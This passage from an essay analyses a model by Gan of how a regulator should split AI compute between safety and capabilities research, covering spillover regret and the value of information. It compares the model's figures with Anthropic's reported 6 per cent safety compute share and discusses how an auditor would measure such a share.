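Across all the budgets and assumptions about later compute use that Gan tried, regret never exceeded 0.28 percentage points without spillover, while the worst regret with spillover was between 4.8 and 8.4 points. Without spillover, the regulator knows in advance what each division will cost customers and how long it will delay AI, so the best choice within the budget hardly depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

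The regret from spillover comes mostly from the regulator's caution in taking compute for safety. With the fixed shares, spillover raises the risk by only 0.63 points, from 58.05 to 58.68 per cent. But it also brings better models to customers sooner, so the regulator could take more compute for safety without exceeding the limit on lost service. A regulator who knew this could reduce the risk to 53.24 per cent, lower than the best possible result without spillover. In this model, a capability externality can therefore help safety if the regulator knows about it. This supports Christiano's view that one should weigh such effects and not simply avoid them.

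The model also supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure capability externalities. Free and perfect information about whether spillover exists would reduce the worst regret in the main case from 5.90 points to zero, while information about whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.90. Larsen and Dean's strict definition would have a similar benefit if auditors could apply it perfectly, because any work with spillover would count as capabilities work, leaving no spillover in the safety share.

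All of this depends on a spillover of a fifth, which Gan assumes without a measurement. That is twice Christiano's guess that a safety researcher speeds up AI a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher, though Gan's figure concerns compute and Christiano's concerns people. More importantly, the company's total compute in the model grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does, so a safety technique that attracts customers can't lead to extra chips. The model therefore covers the technical side effects of safety research but leaves out the commercial ones.

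### How Anthropic classifies its compute

Anthropic has already published a rough version of such a ledger. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers compute allocation, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, 6 per cent of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations. For research led by AI agents, the figure was 12 per cent.

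The 6 per cent is almost the same proportion as in Larsen and Dean's example, where 4 of the 68 points for research and development are for work without capability effects. But the two figures measure different things, because Anthropic categorises research by its subject and Larsen and Dean classify it by its effect. An alignment project that made a model better at following instructions could count as safety research for Anthropic and capabilities research for Larsen and Dean. If a third of Anthropic's safety compute went to such projects, the 6 per cent would fall to 4 under Larsen and Dean's definition.

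The figure is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, so a company could employ many safety researchers and still report a small share. According to Gan, the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week, while Anthropic has told investors that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor enforcing a cap would need records of each job and evidence of its effect on capabilities.
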